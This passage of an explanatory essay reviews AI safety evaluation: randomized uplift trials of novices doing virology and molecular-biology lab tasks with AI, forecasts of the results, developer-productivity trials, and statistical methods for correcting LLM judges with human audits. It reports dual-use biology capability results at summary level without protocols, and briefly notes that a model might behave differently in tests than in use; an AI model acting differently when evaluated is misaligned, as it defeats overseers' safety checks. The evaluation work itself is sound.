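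The largest gain was in growing cells, at 13.6 points (interval −1.8 to 28.1). On average, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gain was 17 points and statistically significant (*P* = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending. It is also one of many results that the researchers tested without adjusting for the number of tests.

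The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. The steps weren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than getting at least 21 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin, which has a chance of about 1 in 180,000. The same people attempted all the steps, and someone who never started a task also missed every later step in it. A few more determined people in one group could have put it ahead on almost every step.

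Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is probably still the best single estimate from the trial because it uses much more of the data, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

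In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, the researchers acknowledge that single tasks are "less direct proxies for end-to-end success". A safety evaluator therefore has to choose between measuring a rare outcome that matters and a less important one that is easier to measure. Choosing between a trial and a benchmark involves the same tradeoff.

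### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
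| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly expected too many people with AI to succeed. The 95% interval for that group's true success rate is about 2% to 13%, and even the superforecasters predicted a higher rate. The forecasters were less clearly wrong about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances. Their overall medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for that ratio. The virologists, whose predictions were the furthest off, expected the smallest relative gain.

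Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change is reasonable, even after so surprising a result, because the trial leaves so much uncertainty about the size of the effect.

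They would have reacted more strongly to a large uplift. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. Most didn't expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of a group with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices with and without AI, but on benchmark questions and computer tasks instead of laboratory work. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

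The study's headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" for novices with AI is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, rose from about 0.05 to a little over 0.2. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a very large gain.

This study helps explain the gap between benchmarks and the laboratory because it keeps the benchmark questions and changes only who answers them, testing people using AI instead of the AI alone. On virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. So novices could get a lot of help from models very similar to the ones in the Active Site trial, at least in answering questions.

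Novices using AI didn't get all the help available. On one set of molecular biology questions, they scored only 25%, while the best model scored 49% by itself. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. People using a model can therefore do worse or better than the model alone, and we can't tell which from the model's own score.

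The evidence has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and not having it rather than being randomly assigned each time. Another 47 people, with science and programming backgrounds, did the coding and longer tasks. On one of these tasks, a virology design problem, the AI group scored slightly lower than the control group (53% versus 58%). Everyone had received the main scientific paper, so there was less for AI to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

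A model can score below experts on a benchmark and still score much higher than novices. If novices score 5% and experts 22%, a model that scores 15% could triple a novice's score. This casts doubt on the common practice of using below-expert scores to rule out danger. According to the METR essay, companies could until recently cite such scores as evidence of low risk.

Benchmark and trial results can also agree. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can rerun the code from published research and get the same results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that the best agents got nearly everything right on a corrected version. They then ran a small randomized experiment with 20 papers, in which people working with an agent finished in less than half the time. The true speedup was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the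 three-hour limit before the person finished. The task in the experiment was almost the same as in the benchmark, and all of it took place on a computer.

### Why the laboratory result was weaker

One popular explanation is hands-on skill. Someone can read how to handle cells without being able to do it, and text may be a poor way to learn. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. (The AI group divided its time among several models, which may have cost each of them some votes.)

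But a lack of hands-on skill doesn't seem to have been the only obstacle, because AI would then have helped least with the most physical work. Instead, the largest gain was in growing cells, which takes sterile handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. AI didn't help people finish the DNA task, although an important part of that task was choosing materials on a computer.

Wrong advice explains that pattern better. In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported on a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND. The analysts read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI. They focused on one decision that needs no laboratory skill: which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join, and by which method.

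Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on part. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

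Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%. The people who chose correctly may have been better at everything, so the others might have failed later anyway. As a rough upper limit, if all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes among its 77 people, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. Better advice could have produced a considerable uplift on this task. The effect on the full set of core tasks would have been smaller, because most people also failed to produce the virus.

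Poor use of the AI probably contributed too. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. Some people hardly used AI. The 2025 models also gave much less reliable advice when the question was badly written, so poor use can itself lead to wrong advice.

Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the idea that people used it too little, because the estimate is very imprecise and participants chose how much to use it. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, so heavy use may be a sign of trouble. The trial randomized access to AI but not how much each person used it, so this comparison has LaLonde's selection problem.

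The gap may also be smaller than it appears, because the trial had low statistical power. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial's interval excludes an uplift as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found for tasks done on a computer, but not one half that size. Low power explains why the trial didn't find a modest benefit, while wrong advice and poor use help to explain why the benefit wasn't large.

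The reanalysis suggests that a new trial might turn out differently. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped much better with badly written questions. But they tested the models' advice, not novices following it, so their result is itself a proxy for a trial with people. As the Active Site trial illustrates, better answers don't always lead to more success in the laboratory.

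### The programmers who were slowed down

In 2025, METR tested whether AI helped experienced developers work on open-source projects they already knew well. It randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. One participant reports on domenic.me that, over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer.

The models scored well on coding benchmarks by the standards of the time. But a benchmark gives a model a clearly described problem and checks its answer with tests, while these developers had to explain the problem, read the AI's code and bring it up to their project's standards. METR later found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests, which is consistent with this difference.

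The developers thought AI had made them faster, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the trial and its sequel. Asking users whether a tool helps is even cheaper than running a benchmark, but here it got the direction of the effect wrong. Companies that survey their staff to measure the benefits of AI could make the same mistake.

METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

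In this second trial, developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both intervals include zero. They range from 38% less to 9% more time for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR considers the data an unreliable signal and thinks they probably understate the benefit. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

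Randomization doesn't prevent this problem, because it makes the comparison fair for the people and tasks in the trial but doesn't affect who joins. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the other half nothing, so the average saving is 20%. If four-fifths of the first group refuse to take part, the average among those who remain is about 7%. The trial's estimate would be unbiased for its participants but far too low for developers in general.

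Participants can bias the result in a similar way by choosing which tasks to submit. One developer in the 2025 trial later described holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. If AI helps most with such tasks, even the first trial may have understated its value for the developers' work overall.

The refusals show that developers value AI, but they don't prove that it now makes developers much faster, since the developers in the first trial had also believed that AI was helping. People may like a tool because it makes work more pleasant, or because they have forgotten how to work without it. A trial could separate these explanations only if enough people agreed to be in the control group.

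### Rules for trials of AI

These difficulties are common. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in fields including biosecurity, education and labor. Models changed during their studies, people's skill with AI varied widely, and it was hard to keep control groups from using AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines on questions such as whether the outcome measures the skill that matters, whether AI access caused the difference, and which people and tasks the result applies to. It recommends that researchers keep the model version fixed, monitor whether the control group uses AI, and state the limits of their conclusions.

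The Active Site trial meets some of these standards better than others. The team blocked AI tools on the control group's computers, and only four of the 76 people reported using AI for the study anyway. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. But the team didn't keep the model versions fixed. Participants got access to two new models during the final weeks, so the result applies to a changing set of models rather than any single one. A real user would also have switched to the newer models, so fixing the version makes a trial easier to interpret but less realistic.

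The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05, which seems poorly suited to safety. The stricter threshold reduces false discoveries, but with the same number of participants it makes a trial more likely to miss a real danger. With the same one-sided test as before, detecting a doubling from the Active Site base rate would take about 470 people in each group instead of 250. If a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, a safety trial should report the largest uplift consistent with its data, whatever threshold it uses.

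### Costs and the case for regular trials

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. The METR essay puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 beat the experts, at an estimated $0.4 million, and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. The trial therefore cost nearly five times as much as the Virology Capabilities Test and about a third less than LAB-Bench.

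This comparison makes the trial look somewhat better than it should, because developers can run a benchmark on every new model for very little extra money. But many benchmarks lose most of their value once models beat the experts, which can happen within months of the benchmark's release. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so a larger trial wouldn't cost proportionally more. According to the essay, skilled staff are harder to find than money. A team of four worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year.

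Time is a bigger problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was under way. The author therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks were still a good guide to what people can do.

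This plan depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds a dangerous uplift, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded. The plan also assumes that a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

Running two trials a year would also be a slow way to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. Each trial gives one estimate for one set of models, and if the estimates are as imprecise as Active Site's, several trials might not show whether higher scores had led to more uplift. Fewer, larger trials might be more useful, or trials that compare old and new models on the same tasks.

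Trials may also understate what people could do outside them. Participants may take months to learn to use a new model well, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful. A determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, with better training or more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial might also overstate the danger. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It simplified some of the tasks and let people work on them separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. It also switched off the safety filters that ordinary users face. The METR essay concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and recommends using them alongside other evidence.

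## Using a few costly measurements to correct many cheap ones

Researchers who check an LLM judge against people usually do so once. If the two agree well enough, they then rely on the judge and stop using the human labels. Hullman and colleagues describe the same habit among social scientists who replace human participants with language models. They contrast it with *statistical calibration*, which keeps the human data in the analysis and uses them to correct the model's errors.

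Calibration makes even a biased judge useful. People label a random sample of outputs, called an audit, to estimate the judge's average error. The developer can then subtract that error from the judge's result for all the outputs.

Suppose a judge marks 30% of 10,000 outputs as harmful. People label a random audit of 200 of them, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge marks harmless | Judge marks harmful | Total |
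|---|---|---|---|
| **People mark harmless** | 136 | 20 | 156 |
| **People mark harmful** | 2 | 42 | 44 |
| **Total** | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The judge clearly overstates the harm. There are two main ways to correct it.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *p* is the true share of harmful outputs, a judge with false-positive rate *α* and false-negative rate *β* flags a share

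*q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *α*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

*p* = (*q* − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*).

In the example, *α* is 20/156 = 12.8% and *β* is 2/44 = 4.5%, so

*p* = (0.300 − 0.128) / (1 − 0.128 − 0.045) = 20.8%.

The denominator is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the numerator. Suppose a weak judge misses 45% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 45% of harmless ones, so its index is 0.1. If 21% of outputs are harmful, it will flag 47.1% of all outputs. A developer who measured its false-positive rate as 44% instead of 45% would estimate that 28% of outputs are harmful. With the better judge in the example, the same one-point mistake would shift the estimate by only about one point. Halving the index also roughly doubles the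 standard error of the estimate.

Even a good test can give a poor estimate if its error rates are measured on a small sample. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a study of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data were compatible with anything from no infections to almost 10%. Most of this uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If she had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

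Crayton had the same difficulty with the study of invented films and cities. Auditing 48 replies per prompt gave a corrected difference of 3.2 points between two prompts, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labeling the replies to both prompts directly had given a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval less than a third as wide.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the example flagged only 10% of a safer model's outputs, the formula would put the harm rate at −3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran into this problem when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different scientific reviews were similar. The model wrongly called three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the paper set the corrected rate to zero.

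One practical advantage of the formula is that a developer can measure the judge's error rates on a collection with far more harmful outputs than usual, provided those rates are the same on ordinary outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't use the error rates. It has three steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts over all 10,000 outputs, which gives 30%.
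2. For each audited output, subtract the judge's verdict from the human one, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. The result is −1 for the 20 false positives, +1 for the two false negatives and 0 for the other 178 outputs, so the average is −18/200, or −9 points.
3. Add the two numbers: 30% − 9% = 21%.

This works because the judge's average equals the human average plus the judge's average error, and a random audit gives an unbiased estimate of that error. The corrected estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the *difference estimator*.

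The standard error has two parts, one for the audit and one for the larger sample:

√(*s*²/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*).

Here *n* is the number of audited outputs, *N* is the number the judge scored and *s*² is the variance of the differences in step 2. In the example, *s*² is 22/200 − 0.09² = 0.102, so the standard error is

√(0.102/200 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about 16.5% to 25.5%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the audit, so having the judge score another 90,000 outputs would hardly help.

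The 200 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 22%, with a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78/200), or 2.9 points. Reaching a standard error of 2.3 points without the judge would take about 320 human labels, so using the judge has the same effect as adding about 120 labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points here, so it reduces the error much less with the same data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples.

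#### Conditions

As in any test of a judge, the labels used to check the judge must not also be used to tune it. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the correction's validity depends on this independence.

The audit sample must also be random, or at least drawn with known selection probabilities. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of non-random sampling on conversations in which users had rated every reply. They made rejected replies about twice as likely to be sampled as the rest, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. Larger samples narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias, so the intervals contained the truth far less often than the intended 95%. Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this, because the judge's errors in such a sample aren't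 typical of its errors elsewhere. Developers often create the same problem by sending human reviewers only the outputs that drew a complaint or an automatic flag.

Finally, the corrected rate estimates how human labelers would have judged all 10,000 outputs, so it includes their errors. If they overlook a tenth of the harmful outputs and make no other mistakes, the corrected rate will be a tenth too low, however large the audit is. The same problem arises with other noisy gold standards, such as the judgments of METR's maintainers.

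### Giving the judge the right weight

The plain method can be worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge and the labelers disagree often enough, the differences in step 2 vary more than the human labels do, and the standard error rises above 2.9 points. A later version, often called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge an adjustable weight *λ*:

estimate = human average + *λ* × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average in the audit).

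In the example, the judge flagged 31% of the audited outputs but 30% of all outputs. The audit therefore contained slightly too many suspicious outputs, so the human figure of 22% is probably a little high. With *λ* = 1, the formula lowers it by one percentage point to 21%, as the plain method does. With *λ* = 0, the judge's labels have no effect and the estimate stays at 22%.

The best weight is about 0.65. A weight of 1 is too high because people confirm only about two-thirds of the judge's flags. With the best weight, the estimate is still a little over 21%, but the standard error falls to 2.0 points, and the judge now adds as much precision as about 230 extra human labels, up from 120. As a judge gets worse, the best weight approaches zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimate does not reduce a bad judge's influence in this way.

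*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the methods on questions with known answers. One test compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
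| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, with tuned weight | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge's Youden's index was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models made the result much worse than no correction and gave a falsely confident interval that excluded the true value. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was useless. Only the prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, but its interval still missed the true value.

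Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model, with an interval, before trusting any correction. But a correction can be wrong even when the indexes don't differ significantly, as with the same judge's indexes of 0.40 and 0.52 for two models on mathematics questions. The true difference between the models was 0.3 points, but Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates estimated it as −8.9 points (interval −15.6 to −3.0).

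### How many outputs to audit

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the audit as a *two-stage sample*. The judge scores everything in the first stage, and people label a part of it in the second. The developer starts by working out how many human labels the study would need without a judge, *n*\*. Kim's variance formula then gives the number needed with one:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1)/(1 − *ρ*²)).

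Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, so *ρ*² is the share of the variation in the human labels that the verdicts can predict. In the worked example, *ρ*² is about 0.55. To get a standard error of 1 point, the developer would need about 1,660 human labels without the judge, but about 825 with the judge's verdicts on 10,000 outputs.

Having the judge score more outputs soon helps very little. However large *N* becomes, the study still needs at least *n*\*(1 − *ρ*²) human labels. In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human labels without a judge, and *ρ*² is 0.7. The study needs 65 human labels if the judge scores 2,000 outputs, and at least 60 however many it scores. When *ρ*² is 0.1, the judge saves few labels. If a study would need 100 human labels without a judge, increasing the judge's sample from 200 to 400 outputs reduces the human labels needed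 only from 95 to 92.

The developer has to estimate *ρ*² from a pilot study before the audit. If the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the audit will be too small, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. An error in the pilot's *ρ*² makes the final interval wider than planned but doesn't bias the final estimate.

### When a judge can at best halve the work

The same correlation sets a limit on any correction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

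1 / (1 − *ρ*²).

They then show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, even if it scores an unlimited number of outputs.

The proof covers yes-or-no labels, unbiased estimates and audits in which every output is equally likely to be chosen. "No more accurate" means that the judge's agreement with the gold standard is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. On a safety test, that score is the share of the model's outputs that are safe, so a judge that meets this condition makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful outputs.

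The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because the judge agrees with people on 89% of outputs and only 78% of outputs are safe. The limit of two therefore doesn't apply, and the ceiling is 1/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.2.

The condition becomes easier to meet as models get safer, so the limit can apply even to a very capable judge when harm is rare. If 98% of a model's outputs are safe, a judge has to agree with people more than 98% of the time to escape the limit. A judge that flags every harmful output and an equal number of harmless ones is right 98% of the time, but half its flags are wrong and it can't quite double the value of the human labels. A judge that called everything safe would also be right 98% of the time and would add nothing.

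Dorner and colleagues also measured the ceiling on two public benchmarks. It was below two, often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts did somewhat better. The potential gain is larger when checking an output is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit rises from two to four.

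### Which outputs to audit

Developers can also improve their estimates by making some outputs more likely to be audited than others. They must know each output's probability of being selected and weight its label by the inverse of that probability.

Kim's example has 1,000 outputs in two equal groups. The judge's verdicts predict human ratings well in one (*ρ*² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (*ρ*² = 0.3). Matching 200 human labels takes at least 94 audits, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Auditing both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The saving is small here, and Kim finds it is at most about 13% even when the judge is much better on one group than on the other.

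Kim's calculation assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. The gain can be much larger when they don't, as with outputs the judge flagged and those it didn't. In the worked example, people called 68% of the flagged outputs harmful but only about 1.4% of the unflagged ones, so labeling another flagged output reduces uncertainty much more than labeling another unflagged one. The best way to divide 200 labels is to audit about 125 of the 3,000 flagged outputs and 75 of the 7,000 unflagged ones. Each audited output then represents about 24 flagged outputs or 93 unflagged ones.

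This reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points. Matching that without the judge would take more than 600 human labels. The gain exceeds the factor of two because the audit no longer gives every output the same chance of being selected. But the 75 unflagged outputs in the audit would include only about one harmful output on average, and finding none or three would change the estimate by one or two points. The usual confidence interval is unreliable with such small counts, so auditing more unflagged outputs than the formula suggests would be sensible.

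#### Choosing questions one at a time

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) extends this idea to choosing each question based on the previous answers. The method estimates a new model's score on a large benchmark without asking every question. It uses older models' results on the same questions to predict whether the new model will answer each one correctly, and it updates the predictions after every answer.

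The method mostly picks questions whose outcome is hard to predict. If *p* is the predicted chance of a correct answer, the ideal selection probability is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A question with a 50% chance of a correct answer should come up about 3.6 times as often as one with a 2% chance. Early on, the method also favors questions that reveal the most about the new model's abilities. Every question keeps some chance of selection, and the estimate is again an average prediction plus a correction:

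average prediction over all *N* questions + (actual result − predicted result) / (*N* × selection probability).

The method averages this quantity over all the questions used. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the selection probabilities are known.

Wu and colleagues used results from 2,200 older models as the record and tested the method on 2,200 newer ones. With complete records, the method needed a fifth to a quarter as many questions as random selection to produce an equally narrow interval. Its 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, including for models released long after the older ones. The advantage was small with only 0.1% of the records, and there is no reason to expect any advantage without useful records or other information. The method also needs extra questions to tune its settings, so it suits organizations that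 test many models on the same benchmark.

The interval covers only the score on that set of questions. It doesn't show how the model would do on other questions or whether the benchmark measures anything that matters.

### Small subgroups

A developer may want a separate harm rate for each topic, such as weapons, self-harm or fraud. If the 200 audited outputs were split evenly across 20 topics, each topic would have only ten human labels. Its corrected estimate would then have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

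Kawano and colleagues deal with this by *smoothing*, which borrows information from the other topics. They correct each topic's estimate with its own labels, then pull it toward the value that a statistical model predicts from all the topics together:

smoothed estimate = *γ* × topic's own estimate + (1 − *γ*) × predicted value.

The weight *γ* on the topic's own estimate is *σ*²/(*σ*² + *d*), where *d* is the square of that estimate's standard error and *σ* measures how much the true rates differ from the predicted values. Suppose a topic's own estimate is 40%, with a standard error of 10 points, the predicted value is 21%, and *σ* is 5 points. Then *γ* is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, and the smoothed estimate is about 25%. With 1,000 labels for that topic, the standard error of its own estimate would be about 1 point, and the smoothed estimate would be 39%.

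An extended version of the method accounts for how topics fit into broader categories, so the estimate for one type of fraud draws more on data from other types of fraud than on data from self-harm. Kawano and colleagues tested both versions on a benchmark and on human-rated conversations, where they knew every true result. Smoothing gave more accurate estimates than using each group's labels alone, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

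But smoothing reduces random error by adding some bias, and that bias can hide the most dangerous topics. If the true rate in the example is 40%, the smoothed figure of 25% makes a very dangerous topic look only slightly worse than average. A team looking for the worst topics should also check the unsmoothed estimates and collect more labels wherever they are high.

### Very rare harms

Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful. A judge catches every harmful output and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones, so it flags about two in 10,000 outputs overall, twice the true rate. A random audit of 200 outputs has a 96% chance of containing none of the flagged ones. In that case, people and the judge will agree on every audited output, and the correction will be zero. The developer will report a rate of two in 10,000 with a very narrow interval, because the estimated variance of the judge's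 errors will also be zero.

Chen and colleagues give a variance formula that uses the judge's true error rates to calculate the real uncertainty. The standard error is about √(0.0001/200), or 7 in 10,000, which is seven times the rate the developer is trying to measure. Reducing it to half the true rate would take about 40,000 human labels, as many as without the judge. The plain correction therefore saves no labels, even though the judge is right 99.99% of the time. Giving the judge the best weight would reduce the number to about 20,000, as the limit of two implies.

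Auditing flagged and unflagged outputs separately solves half of the problem. If the judge scores a million outputs, it will flag about 200, which is few enough for people to read them all. They will find about 100 harmful ones, so the overall rate of harmful outputs is at least one in 10,000.

Finding out what the judge missed takes the most work. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, the rate of missed harm could still be as high as one in 1,000, ten times the rate already found. To show that the judge didn't miss more harm than it caught, people would have to read about 30,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful.

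The developer can instead test the judge on harmful outputs that it has written or collected for the purpose. If the judge catches all of 300 such outputs, its false-negative rate on outputs like these is probably below 1%. This takes 300 examples instead of 30,000 human labels, but it assumes that the harmful outputs a model really produces are as easy to recognize as the test examples.

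## Whether agreement holds for the next model and after release

Researchers test a proxy on existing systems, and developers then use it on new ones. For example, a developer may use an LLM judge that matched experts on last year's models to help decide whether to release a new model, although no expert has read the new model's replies. A random audit corrects the judge's scores only for the set of outputs that was sampled, so the developer has to repeat the audit for each new model or assume that the old correction still applies.

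*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) explains what this assumption involves. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Some companies now replace the users with language models. For this to give the right answer, the model's responses must capture everything about the change that affects people, a condition called *surrogacy*. The relationship between the model's responses and human ones must also be the same in the new test as in the data where researchers learned it, a condition called *comparability*. For example, if 60% of people in the old data clicked when the model's score was 80, then 60% must also click at a score of 80 in the new test.

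Past data can make comparability more or less plausible, but Persson and colleagues point out that nobody can verify it for a new kind of change without new human data. For a safety test, comparability requires that the judge make the same kinds of mistakes on the new model's replies as before, that the test requests resemble those users will send, and that the model behave in the test as it does in use. A new model can break any of these conditions.

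### Predicting a benchmark score from a few questions

Benchmarks are convenient for testing comparability because researchers can run the whole benchmark to find the true score. *Benchmark prediction*, as in the method of Wu, Nair and Candès, uses older models' results and a new model's answers to some of the questions to predict the new model's full score.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. The simple approach of choosing questions at random and using a regression to predict the remaining answers did better than most of them. But accuracy fell markedly when the new models were stronger than those the methods had learned from, and the researchers conclude that benchmark prediction fails "just when it is most needed". In those cases, few methods gave better predictions than the new model's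 average score on a random sample of questions, which uses no data from older models.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar result. The methods learned from models in the bottom 50% or 70% of the rankings and then predicted the scores of the top 30%. All but one predicted those scores less accurately than a model's average score on a random sample of questions.

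The likely reason is that the old data contain no models like the new one. Suppose every old model that got five particular questions right scored about 70% overall. A new model gets all five right but would score 95% overall. The method still predicts about 70%, because no model in the old data with those answers scored much higher.

The exception is a method based on *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, which corrects its predictions much as prediction-powered inference does. Zhang and colleagues found that their version consistently beat the random-sample average, even for stronger models, but the gains were modest and still depended on how similar the models were.

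An earlier paper, *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), had more encouraging results. Predictions from a small number of questions stayed accurate for models released over the following three months. The results don't necessarily conflict, because many newly released models are no stronger than the best older ones. Prediction is harder when a developer is testing its most capable model yet.

### Whether a better score means a better outcome

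Developers often use a proxy to decide whether to make a change, such as a new prompt or an updated model. Schultzberg, a statistician at Spotify, argues that such a decision depends on whether shifts in the proxy predict shifts in the outcome across many past changes. Medical researchers worked on this problem first. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumor size, because it takes years to find out whether a treatment helps patients live longer.

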